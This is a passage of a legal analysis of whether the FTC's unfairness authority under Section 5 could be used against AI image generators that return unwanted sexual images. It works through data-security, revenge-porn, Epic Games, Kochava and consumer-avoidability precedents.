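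In February 2008 a security company called Tiversa downloaded the file. It then offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that it had seen other people searching for and downloading the file. The administrative law judge who later heard the case called this Tiversa's "usual sales pitch." LabMD refused the offer and removed LimeWire. Tiversa wanted to give the FTC information without receiving a formal demand in its own name, because it was discussing a possible sale of the company. It created an entity called the Privacy Institute to receive the demand, and the FTC got the file through that entity in 2009.

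The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013, but the administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency's lawyers had not proved that the company's poor security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. In July 2016 the three commissioners unanimously reversed the dismissal. The FTC said LabMD had lacked "even basic precautions": it had given employees essentially no security training and had never deleted any of the data it collected on more than 750,000 patients.

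The commissioners held that disclosing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury "in and of itself," even without identity theft or financial loss. They also held that leaving the file open to millions of strangers was likely to cause substantial injury. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, they reasoned that a practice can be unfair when the possible harm is large, even if it is unlikely.

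Both holdings would help the FTC in a case over generated images. If exposure can injure a person who loses no money, a fake nude of a real person could plausibly do the same, though a merely surprising picture is much less comparable to a leaked diagnosis. A rule for unlikely but serious harms would also suit an image generator that produces a harmful image once in several thousand requests. But the courts have been less receptive. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, suspended the FTC's order against LabMD while the company appealed. The digital rights group CDT (2017) noted that the court had challenged the FTC's interpretation of substantial injury.

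In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* (2017), a trial judge in the Northern District of California was stricter about likely injury. D-Link sold routers and internet-connected cameras. The FTC alleged that the devices had contained well-known security flaws since 2011, such as login details written permanently into the software, and that attackers could exploit these flaws with widely available tools. The judge agreed that the FTC had authority over data security and did not have to issue detailed standards before suing. He let three of the five deception claims go ahead. But he dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose camera or data had been accessed and so had alleged "a mere possibility of injury at best."

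The judge left the FTC a way to try again. According to Hogan Lovells' *Court Trims FTC Complaint Asserting Deception and Unfairness Claims*, he suggested that buying a device that was not reasonably secure might come close to substantial injury if the FTC tied the claim to what D-Link had told buyers.

D-Link is a closer match for an image generator than BJ's or Wyndham, because the flaw was in the product itself. Under the judge's approach, the FTC could not sue merely because a model could turn a harmless prompt into a sexual image. It would have to identify people who had received such an image. Shane Jones and the reporters who repeated his tests of Copilot Designer received them, but they were looking for failures, so the FTC would do better to find ordinary users.

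### An order too vague to enforce

In June 2018, the Eleventh Circuit decided LabMD's appeal without resolving the dispute over injury. The judges assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly and asked whether a court could enforce the FTC's order, which required the company to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

Tjoflat, who wrote the opinion, imagined what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying the order. An FTC expert testifies that a reasonable program must include some measure, x, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot tell which expert is right, and the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt x anyway, he has rewritten the order. The FTC may then come back for y and z, until the judge is running the company as the agency wishes. LabMD could face a penalty of up to $41,484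 for a violation, or that much every day if it continued. Punishing a company under such an imprecise order might violate due process, and the court threw the order out.

A narrower order might have survived. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. The agency usually defends broader terms by citing the "fencing-in" doctrine, which lets an order go beyond the exact violation to prevent similar ones. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* pointed out that the court did not discuss this doctrine.

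Tjoflat also interpreted unfairness more narrowly than the Third Circuit had. In his view, a practice is unfair only if it causes an injury that meets the three conditions and also violates a standard already established in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The commissioners had not named such a standard, so he supplied the common law of negligence. This requirement fits awkwardly with the 1994 statute, which forbids the FTC to rely mainly on public policy. In the Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia), the agency apparently must base its case on an established legal policy without making that policy its main basis.

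For nonconsensual intimate imagery, the FTC could cite privacy law and the statutes against such images. It would have more trouble with a case in which an adult asks for a picture of a car accident and gets one of a woman in her underwear. Negligence law protects people from careless injury to their bodies and property, but it offers much less protection from emotional distress alone.

### Law made by settlement

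Critics have complained about the FTC's method since BJ's. Eric Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, wrote that it was unclear what BJ's had done wrong "except get caught." He could not tell how its practices differed from industry standards, and if they did not, every business that handled credit cards had reason to worry. The complaint partly addressed this, since BJ's had broken the banks' rules by keeping card details too long. But the FTC did not explain which of the five failings were decisive, or whether a company with only two of them would have complied with the law.

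Settlements can also seem more authoritative than they are. BJ's settled, so nobody found that it had broken the law, but Kelley Drye told its clients that BJ's "was found to have violated the FTC Act."

The Third Circuit accepted part of this criticism but ruled for the FTC. The judges agreed that consent orders were "of little use" to Wyndham in working out what the law required. They found the complaints more informative, but wondered whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read them. When they asked how a company would have known to look, the FTC's lawyer answered that a "careful general counsel" pays attention to what the agency is doing.

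The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018) defend the FTC, arguing that its complaints and settlements work much like the common law, which judges develop one case at a time. The settlements bind only the parties to them, but the agency has been consistent. It bases its idea of reasonable security on widely used standards such as NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and the international standard ISO 27001. Solove and Hartzog think Tjoflat overlooked this when he called the order indeterminate.

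Solove and Hartzog also expect his ruling to backfire. Under a vague order, a company can choose its own safeguards and change them as threats change. A specific order puts the FTC in charge of the details, some of which will soon be out of date. They write that businesses cannot have rules that are both flexible and specific, though they want both.

The comparison with the common law is only partly convincing. In a common-law case, both sides argue and a judge explains who won and why, whereas the FTC writes its complaints alone and no court tests them if the company settles. The point about published standards is stronger, because a company can follow NIST 800-53 without reading any settlements. However, that point applies least well to image models, which is a disadvantage for the FTC.

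### A security order rewritten for an image model

The FTC's data security orders barely changed between BJ's in 2005 and LabMD in 2016. Both required a written security program, in mostly the same words. The LabMD order added a clause on service providers and required the company to notify the patients whose data it had exposed. Since losing to LabMD in court, the FTC has generally written more specific orders, which name safeguards such as encryption and require a senior executive to certify compliance every year.

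An order for an image generator could keep the same structure:

| Data security order | Version for an image generator |
| --- | --- |
| Put named employees in charge of the program | Put someone in charge who can delay or withdraw a model |
| Identify risks to personal information | Measure how often harmless prompts produce sexual images, with separate figures for women and men |
| Adopt safeguards and test them regularly | Check every finished image before the user sees it, and test the filter on AI-generated images that people have labeled |
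| Choose service providers that can protect data, and bind them by contract | Obtain the developer's test results, and require it by contract to help fix failures |
| Adjust the program after tests or changes in the business | Repeat the tests before releasing a new model, preset or prompt rewriter |
| Hire an independent assessor every two years | Give outside testers access to the product and its incident logs |
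| Keep records that cast doubt on compliance | Log user reports, staff warnings and images that the filter missed |
| Certify compliance every year (recent orders) | Have a senior executive certify the test results |

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy their models, but an order like those in the data security cases would leave the model in use and regulate how the company runs it.

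The clause on service providers would help when one company develops a model and another deploys it. For example, Microsoft could not retrain DALL·E 3 itself, but an order could forbid it to offer the model in Copilot Designer until OpenAI had supplied test results for harmless prompts.

The records clause required BJ's to keep for five years any document that called its compliance into question, and to show it to the FTC on request. Such a clause would cover warnings like Jones's. If Microsoft had been under a similar order in December 2023, the FTC could have asked for his internal reports without waiting for him to write a letter.

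Satisfying the Eleventh Circuit would be the hardest part. A judge could easily check compliance with an order to run a filter on every finished image, but a company could obey that order with a filter that catches almost nothing. One of the three moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested did no better than chance. The order would therefore need to set a level of performance, such as no more than one sexual image per 1,000 generated from harmless prompts.

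Even a numerical limit leaves room for argument. Suppose the limit is one sexual image in 1,000, and an assessor generates 10,000 images with a product whose true rate is exactly that. The average count would be ten, but chance alone could easily put it anywhere from four to 17. If the order treated 11 as a violation, this product would fail about four tests in ten despite meeting the standard. If the order treated 18 as a violation, this product would fail less than 2% of the time, but one with a rate 50% above the limit would pass about three tests in four. A larger sample would distinguish the two products more reliably. The order would also have to say who decides whether an image is sexual, since the raters in the study by Dinkar and colleagues agreed only moderately.

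The timetable would need changing too. BJ's had to hire an assessor every two years for twenty years, and the order was due to expire in September 2025. Developers replace image models much more often, so a model could be released and withdrawn between two tests. Solove and Hartzog's worry about specific orders is also greater here. If the FTC had required a company to use the best image filter of 2023 for twenty years, the company might still be running it in 2043.

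### Where the comparison breaks down

The FTC's case is simpler when a harmless prompt produces a sexual image than in a typical data breach, because there is no intruder and the company can't claim, as Wyndham did, that criminals victimized it. A user who asks for a nude picture of a classmate is more like a hacker, so the FTC would have to rely on the Third Circuit's reasoning about foreseeable harm.

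The larger difference is in what companies already know how to do. By 2008 any competent security manager knew about default passwords and firewalls and could look up other precautions. Developers of image models also know the main safeguards, but these work unevenly, and no standard as authoritative as NIST 800-53 sets an acceptable failure rate. Many security failings are also yes-or-no matters, such as whether a hotel has changed its default password, while an image model has a failure rate that its developer can lower but probably cannot bring to zero.

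The security cases would therefore be most useful against a company that had done almost nothing to prevent unsafe outputs. An image generator with no output filter is much like a hotel network with no firewall. The FTC would also have a strong case against a company that ignored repeated reports of the same failure, because the repeated attacks on Wyndham helped persuade the Third Circuit that it had fair notice. But if a company tested its product before every release and ran a good filter, and the product still produced one sexual image per 1,000 harmless requests, the FTC would find little support in BJ's or Wyndham for calling the company's conduct unreasonable.

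## Whether an unwanted image is a substantial injury

Releasing an image generator without an output filter may be as careless as running a hotel network without a firewall, but to prove the practice unfair, the FTC must also show that the images cause or are likely to cause substantial injury. In many data security cases, it could point to stolen money. An unwanted sexual image does not cause that kind of loss, and emotional distress may be the only harm to the people it upsets.

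The FTC's 1980 Unfairness Statement weighs against treating an unwanted image as a substantial injury. The commissioners wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair." They promised, for example, not to ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs, a fear that an advertisers' trade group had raised with Congress. They expected substantial injury to involve lost money in most cases, though risks to health and safety could also count.

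They were more generous in the footnotes:

- A small harm can be substantial if it falls on a large number of people.
- An injury can also be substantial if it raises "a significant risk of concrete harm." In the Philip Morris razor blade settlement, for instance, the commissioners did not mention any child who had been cut.
- Emotional effects might "possibly" support a case in an extreme situation where the FTC could clearly demonstrate tangible injury. The commissioners compared this to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors.

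The exception for extreme cases is narrow because it still requires tangible injury. In its 1993 report on the bill that became the three-part test, a Senate committee similarly wrote that emotional impact and more subjective harm "alone" were not intended to make an injury unfair. The Eleventh Circuit quoted that passage in 2016 when it suspended the FTC's order against LabMD. The word "alone" leaves room for distress that comes with lost work, medical bills or a threat to someone's safety.

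### Four cases that went beyond money

From November 2011 to April 2013, Craig Brittain ran a website where he posted nude photographs of more than 1,000 people, the vast majority of them women, with personal details such as names, phone numbers and links to Facebook profiles. According to the FTC's *Craig Brittain, Individually; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2015), he asked visitors to send in pictures of other people and posed as a woman on Craigslist to trick women into sending their own. Visitors could offer a bounty of at least $100 for pictures of a particular person. He also advertised two services that would remove photographs for a substantial fee, without revealing that he owned both.

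The FTC called it unfair to post the pictures for profit without the consent of people who could reasonably expect them to stay private. Its analysis covered Brittain's conduct in detail but did not identify the injury. In a blog post, the FTC came closer, reporting that strangers had used the site to track down some of the women. Many people had also written to Brittain, distraught that anyone who searched for their names could find the pictures. They feared for their families, reputations and job prospects. Brittain settled, so no judge considered whether those fears amounted to substantial injury.

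The FTC was much more thorough three years later, when it and the state of Nevada sued the operators of MyEx, a larger site of the same kind with about 12,620 entries. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) listed removal fees of $499 to $2,800, lost jobs, medical and legal bills, time spent with the police, depression, anxiety, and threats from strangers. It also described posting the images as an invasion of privacy and a harm in its own right.

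The agency supported this with complaints from the people affected. One was about to start student teaching at a high school and feared that a single pupil's online search could end their career. Another had lost a business contract and taken a low-paid job. A third had stopped sleeping and eating and was hiding at home.

A former president of the company behind MyEx settled. The company and another former officer never defended the case. In its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment and Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada therefore took the FTC's allegations as true, ordered the site closed and ordered the defendants to pay $2,022,930. It also found that the complaint stated a valid claim. That finding has some value as precedent, but it is one sentence long and nobody had argued the other side.

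The case against Epic Games involved voice and text chat rather than intimate pictures of the kind on Brittain's site. Epic's video game Fortnite, which has had more than 400 million players, matched children and teenagers with strangers and turned chat on by default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022), filed on the FTC's behalf, alleged that young players had suffered bullying, threats and sexual harassment, and that the game exposed them to "psychologically traumatizing issues, such as suicide and self-harm." Shortly after the game's launch in 2017, Epic's director of user experience asked the company's leaders for "basic toxicity prevention."

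Epic settled too, but the government had also accused it of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which carries civil penalties. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of how strong Epic's lawyers thought the unfairness claim was.

### Kochava and the loss of privacy

Of the four defendants, only Kochava, a data broker, made a court decide what counts as injury. It sold mobile phone location data, precise to within about ten meters, that could reveal a visit to an abortion clinic or a place of worship. The FTC sued in 2022, arguing that buyers might use the data to harm people through stigma, discrimination or violence, and that the loss of privacy was itself an injury.

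In May 2023, the judge accepted both theories in principle but dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown a severe enough loss of privacy and had shown only that ill-intentioned buyers "could theoretically" harm people, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge. The judge allowed the FTC to refile.

The FTC's new complaint covered far more data, alleging that Kochava also sold profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 facts about each, and records of which apps people used. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), the judge found the invasion of privacy "substantial both in quantity and quality" and let the case go ahead. He also accepted the theory about later harm, because the FTC now gave real examples of others using location and app data to target people. Kochava objected that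 none of those examples involved its data, but the judge answered that harm from similar data supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm.

MediaPost's *Kochava Must Face FTC Privacy Charges, Judge Confirms* reports that Kochava again failed to avoid the charges after the FTC amended its complaint in July 2024. Kochava settled in May 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

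| Case | Injury the government alleged | People injured | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brittain (2015) | Private images made public without consent | People in the photographs | Consent order |
| MyEx (2018) | Fees, lost jobs, medical and legal costs, distress, harassment | People in the photographs | One settlement, and a default judgment against two defendants |
| Epic Games (2022) | Bullying, threats, sexual harassment, traumatic content | Children and teenagers who played the game | Settlement |
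| Kochava (2022–2026) | Loss of privacy, and the risk of stigma, discrimination, violence and distress | Phone users | One dismissal, two rulings for the FTC, then a settlement |

None of these cases went to trial. The rulings in *Kochava* establish that a loss of privacy can be a substantial injury if the FTC proves its allegations, but the FTC never had to prove them. LabMD got a full hearing, but its appeal left the question of injury open.

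### People depicted in generated images

The FTC would have the strongest evidence of injury when a generated sexual image shows a real person. Most of the harm in the MyEx complaint arose because people who knew the victim, or wanted to find her, could see the picture next to her name. A generated picture can do the same damage, because an employer who searches for a job applicant and finds a nude photograph probably won't investigate whether it is real.

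The FTC has already treated a fake image as a substantial injury. In its case against MyEx, it quoted a complaint from the parent of a girl whose face had been pasted onto a picture of a naked woman. The supposed removal service asked for $499.99 to take it down. In a template for warning letters to online platforms, the FTC (2026) cited the MyEx case and added that the nonconsensual distribution of intimate images can include images made with AI. This statement is in a footnote and has no legal force of its own, but it suggests that the agency would not excuse a company just because the body in the picture was artificial.

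However, people can tell that some generated images are fake. When Grok replied to a woman's photo on X with a version of her in a bikini, other users could see the request and knew that she had not posed for it. She is less likely to lose her job over such a picture than over one that people believed was real. She may still face humiliation and harassment, but the FTC's case would then rely more on the purely emotional harm that the 1980 commissioners put aside. The agency would want to find women who had received threats, paid for treatment or given up work.

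It also matters who publishes the image. Brittain and the operators of MyEx put pictures on the open internet themselves, and Grok did something similar when it posted its edits publicly on X. An ordinary image app gives the picture only to the user, who might delete it, keep it or send it to a whole school. If he keeps it to himself, the depicted person may never find out, and that is hard to call a substantial injury under the theory about later harm, at least until he shares it. The privacy theory from *Kochava* does not fit perfectly either, because Kochava sold true facts about people and a fake nude reveals none about anyone's body. The wrong seems closer to a misuse of the person's likeness.

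The MyEx evidence has its own weaknesses. The FTC chose which complaints to quote, presumably picking some of the worst, and did not estimate how many people pictured on the site had lost work or needed treatment. Most of the complaints also appear to concern real photographs. They show convincingly that intimate images can ruin lives, but a company defending its image generator could fairly ask how often fake images cause the same harm.

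### Children who receive sexual content

*Epic Games* is the closest precedent for cases in which a child receives sexual content. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2022) supported the unfairness claim because she had reason to believe that Epic knew its product presented "a substantial risk of harm" and "did not take simple steps" to reduce it. Her vote carries some weight because she had dissented from other FTC actions that she thought exceeded the agency's powers.

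Wilson described three criminal cases involving Fortnite. A man who had met a 13-year-old boy in the game flew from Pennsylvania to Georgia to see him and was arrested there. A soldier sent sexual images to a girl who had told him she was 13. Another man coerced a child into making sexual images and pleaded guilty to federal charges. These are strong examples because two ended in convictions, but Wilson did not estimate how often such crimes began in Fortnite. She also cited more than 44,000 reports in 2021 of adults enticing children online for sexual acts, a figure that covers far more than one game.

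An image generator can't meet a child in person. If a child asks for a picture of a car accident and gets one of a woman in her underwear, the injury is much milder than anything in Wilson's examples. The closest allegation in the Epic complaint is about traumatizing content, and the government never had to prove it. The FTC would need evidence that the particular images harm children, probably from psychologists, and would have a stronger case with graphic pornography than with a suggestive picture.

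A companion chatbot that makes sexual advances to a child is much more like Fortnite's chat. The contact can continue for weeks and imitate the way adults groom children, and the company may have received complaints from parents. Epic let strangers contact children, whereas a chatbot company's own product makes the advances. That probably makes the chatbot company's responsibility easier to establish, though the FTC would still have to show what the conversations did to the children.

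### Adults who were merely surprised

The FTC would have a hard time showing substantial injury to an adult who asks for a picture of a woman reading on a beach and gets one of a naked woman. The user can close the window and try again. The image may annoy or disgust them, but their case is very close to that of the offended television viewer whom the commissioners declined to protect in 1980.

The footnote about small harms to many people is better read as letting the FTC add up only harms of a kind that counts in the first place. Financial loss counts, so a company that wrongly takes one dollar from each of 10,000 customers has caused a $10,000 injury. If offense could be added up the same way, an advertisement that irritated a million viewers would cause a substantial injury, and the promise about tastes and social beliefs would mean nothing. A generator that produces 10,000 unwanted sexual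 images, each a small annoyance, therefore probably does not cause a substantial injury through numbers alone.

Some adults would have more to complain of:

- A teacher who displays the result to a class, or an employee who generates it during a meeting, could face discipline at work.
- A user who uploads her own photo for a business portrait and gets back a nude version is a depicted person as well as a customer.
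- A subscriber may have paid for a tool that is unfit for work or family use. This resembles the argument that the *D-Link* judge suggested to the FTC, in which the injury is the purchase of a defective product.

The subscriber's claim is the simplest because it concerns money. But each person's loss would be small, and free users could not make the claim. It also depends largely on what the company had told its customers, so the FTC would again be relying on deception rather than unfairness.

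### Whether a depicted person is a consumer

The unfairness test requires injury "to consumers," but Section 5 does not define "consumers." A woman whose classmate generates a nude picture of her may never have used the app. If "consumers" means the company's customers, the statute does not cover injuries like hers, which are the strongest evidence of harm.

In its MyEx complaint, the FTC called the people in the photographs consumers without arguing that they were. The site had at least offered some of them a service, since it demanded money to remove their pictures, but the FTC made the removal fees a separate count. Its first count covered only the posting of the pictures, so it applied equally to people who had never paid or been asked to pay. The Nevada judge accepted both counts without discussing whether these people were consumers, and there was no opponent to raise the question.

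The FTC has apparently never required injured consumers to have bought something directly from the company. The small children who might have found Philip Morris's razor blades were not its customers. Doctors sent LabMD their patients' samples and received the results, so many patients may never have chosen the laboratory. The phone users in *Kochava* dealt with the apps on their phones and, according to the FTC, did not know that Kochava was collecting their data.

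There is a respectable argument on the other side that not everyone a business hurts is a consumer. The Unfairness Statement is mostly about people who shop, compare products and avoid bad ones. The second part of the test, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, also seems meant for people who had some choice to make. If "consumer" covered anyone a business hurts, the word would not limit who is protected, and a pedestrian hit by a delivery van could be the victim of an unfair trade practice.

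The statute's history favors the wider reading. When Congress added unfair practices to Section 5 in 1938, Senator Burton Wheeler said the aim was to make the injured consumer "of equal concern before the law" with the injured merchant. The merchants the FTC already protected were competitors who had bought nothing from the offending company. A court could sensibly protect depicted people without protecting every bystander by asking whether the injury comes from the ordinary use of a product sold to the public. An injury from an app that undresses people in photos clearly meets that test. The company behind a general image model would argue that such pictures are an abuse of its product. Nobody has litigated the point, and a well-funded defendant would certainly raise it.

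### What "likely" means when failures are rare

Courts disagree about what "likely to cause" means. In its case against LabMD, the FTC read the phrase to cover a "significant risk," including a small chance of a large injury, and cited four dictionaries. The Eleventh Circuit looked at the same definitions, which included "probable" and "reasonably expected," and concluded that something with a low likelihood could not be "likely."

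That view was preliminary. The judges suspended the order because LabMD had raised a serious legal question and had already closed, with less than $5,000 in cash. They never returned to the subject. But they doubted the FTC's reading even though courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute it administers, which they no longer have to do.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho sided with the FTC in *Kochava* and treated a "significant risk" of concrete harm as enough. The phrase comes from the 1980 footnote, through a Ninth Circuit decision. A skeptic could point out that the commissioners explained in the footnote when an injury is "substantial", not when it is "likely", and that Congress wrote both words into the statute in 1994.

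For an image generator, much depends on what one counts. The chance that the next harmless prompt will injure someone is tiny. But the statute asks whether the company's *practice* is likely to cause injury, and the practice is to answer millions of prompts. If each failure is independent, the chance of at least one serious injury is

P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

where n is the number of harmless prompts, p is the chance that a prompt produces a sexual image, and q is the chance that such an image seriously injures somebody. Suppose that a product answers 10 million harmless prompts and one in 1,000 goes wrong, which gives about 10,000 sexual images. These are the results for different values of q:

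| Share of images that cause serious injury (q) | Expected serious injuries | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | About 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |

This suggests that a rare failure can meet even the Eleventh Circuit's standard if the product is popular enough. Each prompt to an image generator creates a new risk, whereas LabMD had leaked one file years earlier, and the judges thought it improbable that someone had downloaded it and was still waiting to misuse it.

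However, the calculation also shows that the failure rate is not enough on its own. Researchers can measure p by running harmless prompts and counting the results. Finding q is much harder because it depends on who sees the image and what happens afterwards. It may be close to zero for a surprised adult, but the MyEx complaints suggest that it is far higher for a convincing nude of a real person, posted under her name. One expected injury in 10 million prompts might count as "likely" without being substantial, unless it were very serious. In *International Harvester*, the FTC relied on twelve serious burn injuries that had already happened, one of them fatal.

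Once a product has been on the market for a while, the FTC can avoid much of this by finding people the product has injured. The word "likely" matters most when a company is about to release a new model or has just added a feature. *Kochava* would help the FTC in those cases by letting it cite harm from similar products. For example, if another company copied Grok's photo-editing feature with no additional safeguards, the FTC could cite what happened to the women on X. Under *D-Link*, the FTC would have to wait until the new product injured someone. Trial judges issued both rulings, so neither binds other courts.

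### The case for a narrow reading

Several critics think the FTC has already gone too far. Douglas Meal argues in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) that the *Kochava* judge was wrong to treat an invasion of privacy as a substantial injury and to equate "likely" with a significant risk. He says these rulings either have no precedent or conflict with earlier ones, and that they would expand the FTC's power in every area of consumer protection, not only in privacy.

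The text and history support this position. The commissioners promised in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, the Senate committee repeated the point in 1993, and Congress enacted the test in 1994. The commissioners made their promise just after the fight over children's advertising, to keep the test focused on harms that a judge can check, such as financial loss, broken bones and lost jobs. Distress is harder to check because it depends on the person who feels it.

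Relaxing the rule is especially risky for sexual images, because people disagree so much about them. Some would be upset by a bare shoulder, others by a breastfeeding mother or two men kissing. If distress is an injury, a majority of the commissioners could decide whose distress to count, and a new majority could decide differently a few years later. Companies would then have a reason to block anything that might upset whoever runs the agency.

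The usual reply is that the FTC would be protecting consent, not taste. Users could still have the sexual images they ask for, and the injury would arise only when someone receives or appears in an image without agreeing to it. Herrine points out that even in its most cautious decades the agency occasionally used unfairness against conduct such as harassment, where the problem was not a lack of information. Three former federal officials write in Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* that the wider view of privacy also has support from both parties. The FTC sued Kochava under President Biden and settled with it under President Trump.

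This reply is persuasive when the injured people are the ones depicted. Legislatures have already decided that such images are harmful, so the commissioners would not have to rely on their own sense of decency. The FTC noted in the MyEx complaint that 38 states and the District of Columbia had laws against sharing intimate images in certain circumstances. However, those laws can serve only as supporting evidence. A defender of the narrow reading might argue that specific laws make a broad use of Section 5 unnecessary, though Wyndham made a similar argument about data security and lost.

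Lack of consent is a much weaker reason to call an image an injury when an adult gets a nude they didn't request. An adult who gets an unrequested picture of two men kissing didn't consent to it either, and very few people would want the FTC to treat that as an injury. To distinguish the two, the agency would have to say that nudity is worse, which is a judgment about taste unless it can point to some further harm.

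## Whether people could have avoided the harm

Even a substantial injury is not unfair if consumers could reasonably have avoided it. A company accused over an unwanted image would probably argue that it warned its users and that anyone who disliked the risk could have changed a setting or used another product.

This condition follows from the FTC's policy of trusting buyers to choose for themselves, but the word "reasonably" limits it. The FTC conceded in a footnote to the Unfairness Statement that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product or by suing for damages afterwards. It added that these steps may be too expensive for individuals. A company therefore can't win just by naming something the user could have done.

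### Termites, credit cards and free games

The most useful test of whether people could have avoided a harm comes from *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (Clark, 1988). Between 1966 and 1975, the pest control company Orkin sold "lifetime" termite guarantees that customers could renew for a fixed annual fee. In August 1980 it began telling about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was higher. By 1984 the increase had brought in more than $7 million. The FTC found the increase unfair, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed, accepting the agency's account of how people avoid harm. They can avoid it beforehand if they have "reason to anticipate the impending harm and the means to avoid ..." or limit the damage afterwards if they know of a way to do so.

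Orkin's customers could neither anticipate the fee increase nor limit the harm afterward. Nothing in their contracts suggested that the fee could rise. The company later restored the old fee for about 21,500 people, but it told customers about the restoration only if they complained. Branch managers had instructions to ask anyone who claimed to own a pamphlet promising a fixed fee to read the promise aloud, and to blame a computer mistake if the wording matched. Orkin also argued that customers could have gone to a competitor, but it had no evidence that any competitor would have kept the fee fixed. Clark added that customers would have had to search for a reliable firm and make a new agreement.

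Companies have a better precedent in *Gary Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada, N.A., et al* (Nelson, 2012), a credit card dispute. A man applied online for a Best Buy card after reading about its rewards in a newspaper advertisement. The terms were in a scrolling box that at first showed only a heading about privacy. He ticked a box to accept the terms without reading them, and the card arrived with a $59 annual fee. The Ninth Circuit applied the FTC Act's test to his claim under California law and held that he could have avoided the fee.

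According to Courthouse News, the judges thought that the advertisement's disclaimer, "other restrictions may apply," and the bold type on the application page gave the customer "reason to anticipate" a fee. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that he could also have abandoned the application or closed the account within 90 days. He never activated the card but paid the fee for five years. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2012) was unconvinced by the point about the disclaimer, because she would take "other restrictions" to mean that the bank might turn some applicants down.

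In 2016 John Coughenour, a trial judge in Seattle, reached the opposite result in *FTC v. Amazon*. Amazon's Appstore carried games, many of them for children, in which a player could buy a "boatload of doughnuts" or a "can of stars" with real money charged to a parent's account. Charges ranged from 99 cents to $99.99, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Amazon Faces Judgment in Case Over In-App Fees for Children*. In 2012 Amazon began requiring a password for charges of $20 or more, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children*, but the change did not cover smaller charges.

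Amazon argued that a reasonable customer would "identify and sidestep a potential injury." In extracts that the FTC published, Judge Coughenour answered that most customers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and had no reason to expect charges in an app labeled "FREE." Amazon displayed the words "In-App Purchasing," but in smaller type than the rest of the screen. Users could click on the words to learn more, but they did not look like a link.

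Refunds did not defeat the claim against Amazon either. Many customers never noticed the charges, and those who did spent time getting their money back, which Coughenour counted as a further injury. Amazon's stated policy was also that these purchases were final (Carrier Management, 2016).

The think tank TechFreedom objected to the ruling. In *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design*, its president, Berin Szóka, predicted that the web would become "a lot less user-friendly and a lot more ugly." Coughenour thought one clear request for permission at the start could be smoother than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable" password prompts.

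The two cases can be reconciled by looking at what consumers already knew. Most people know that credit cards can carry fees, so a vague disclaimer was enough to prompt a careful applicant to read the terms. Few parents in 2011 knew that a free game could lead to charges. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a picnic is more like those parents, because nothing about the request suggests that the result might be sexual.

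### When the prompt was harmless

Suppose an image generator displays the warning "output may be inappropriate." The warning is vague, because "inappropriate" could mean ugly, tasteless or off the subject. It also tells users that some images may be bad without giving them a precaution to take, and they can't tell which images are bad until they have seen them. International Harvester's manual had the opposite fault, since it gave drivers a precaution but not the reason for it.

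Even a model's developers often can't predict its mistakes, so its users have little chance of doing so. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) quotes a White House plan's concession that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output."

A better warning would help the company. If users were told before their first image that about one harmless request in 1,000 returns something sexual, they would have reason to anticipate it, and the company could argue that they could have avoided it by not using the product. For a free app that people use for fun, a court might well agree, since Davis too could have walked away. The FTC could reply that Orkin's customers were also free to cancel, and more than 42,000 did, but the agency still found that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm. However, Orkin had promised those customers a fixed fee,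 whereas a new user who declines the app gives up nothing that the company owes them. The FTC's reply would be stronger for employees or students who must use the tool their office or school has chosen.

Terms of service are a weaker defence than a warning on the screen. Davis lost partly because the advertisement and the application page pointed him to the terms, and because he could still cancel after learning of the fee. If a company mentions unexpected sexual content only deep in its terms, where no one has a reason to look, its position is closer to Amazon's, which relied on small print.

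A company can best argue that users could have avoided the harm if it offers a safe mode that checks finished images as well as prompts, and users know about it. If the company leaves the mode off by default and hides it in a menu, most people will never decide whether to use it. If the mode was on and a sexual image still got through, the defence fails because the user had already done what the company asked.

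Rewording the prompt is hardly a precaution. A user could add "fully clothed" to a request for a picnic image, but only someone who already expected trouble would think of it. Adding those words to "car accident," the prompt that Shane Jones reported to the FTC, would be even stranger.

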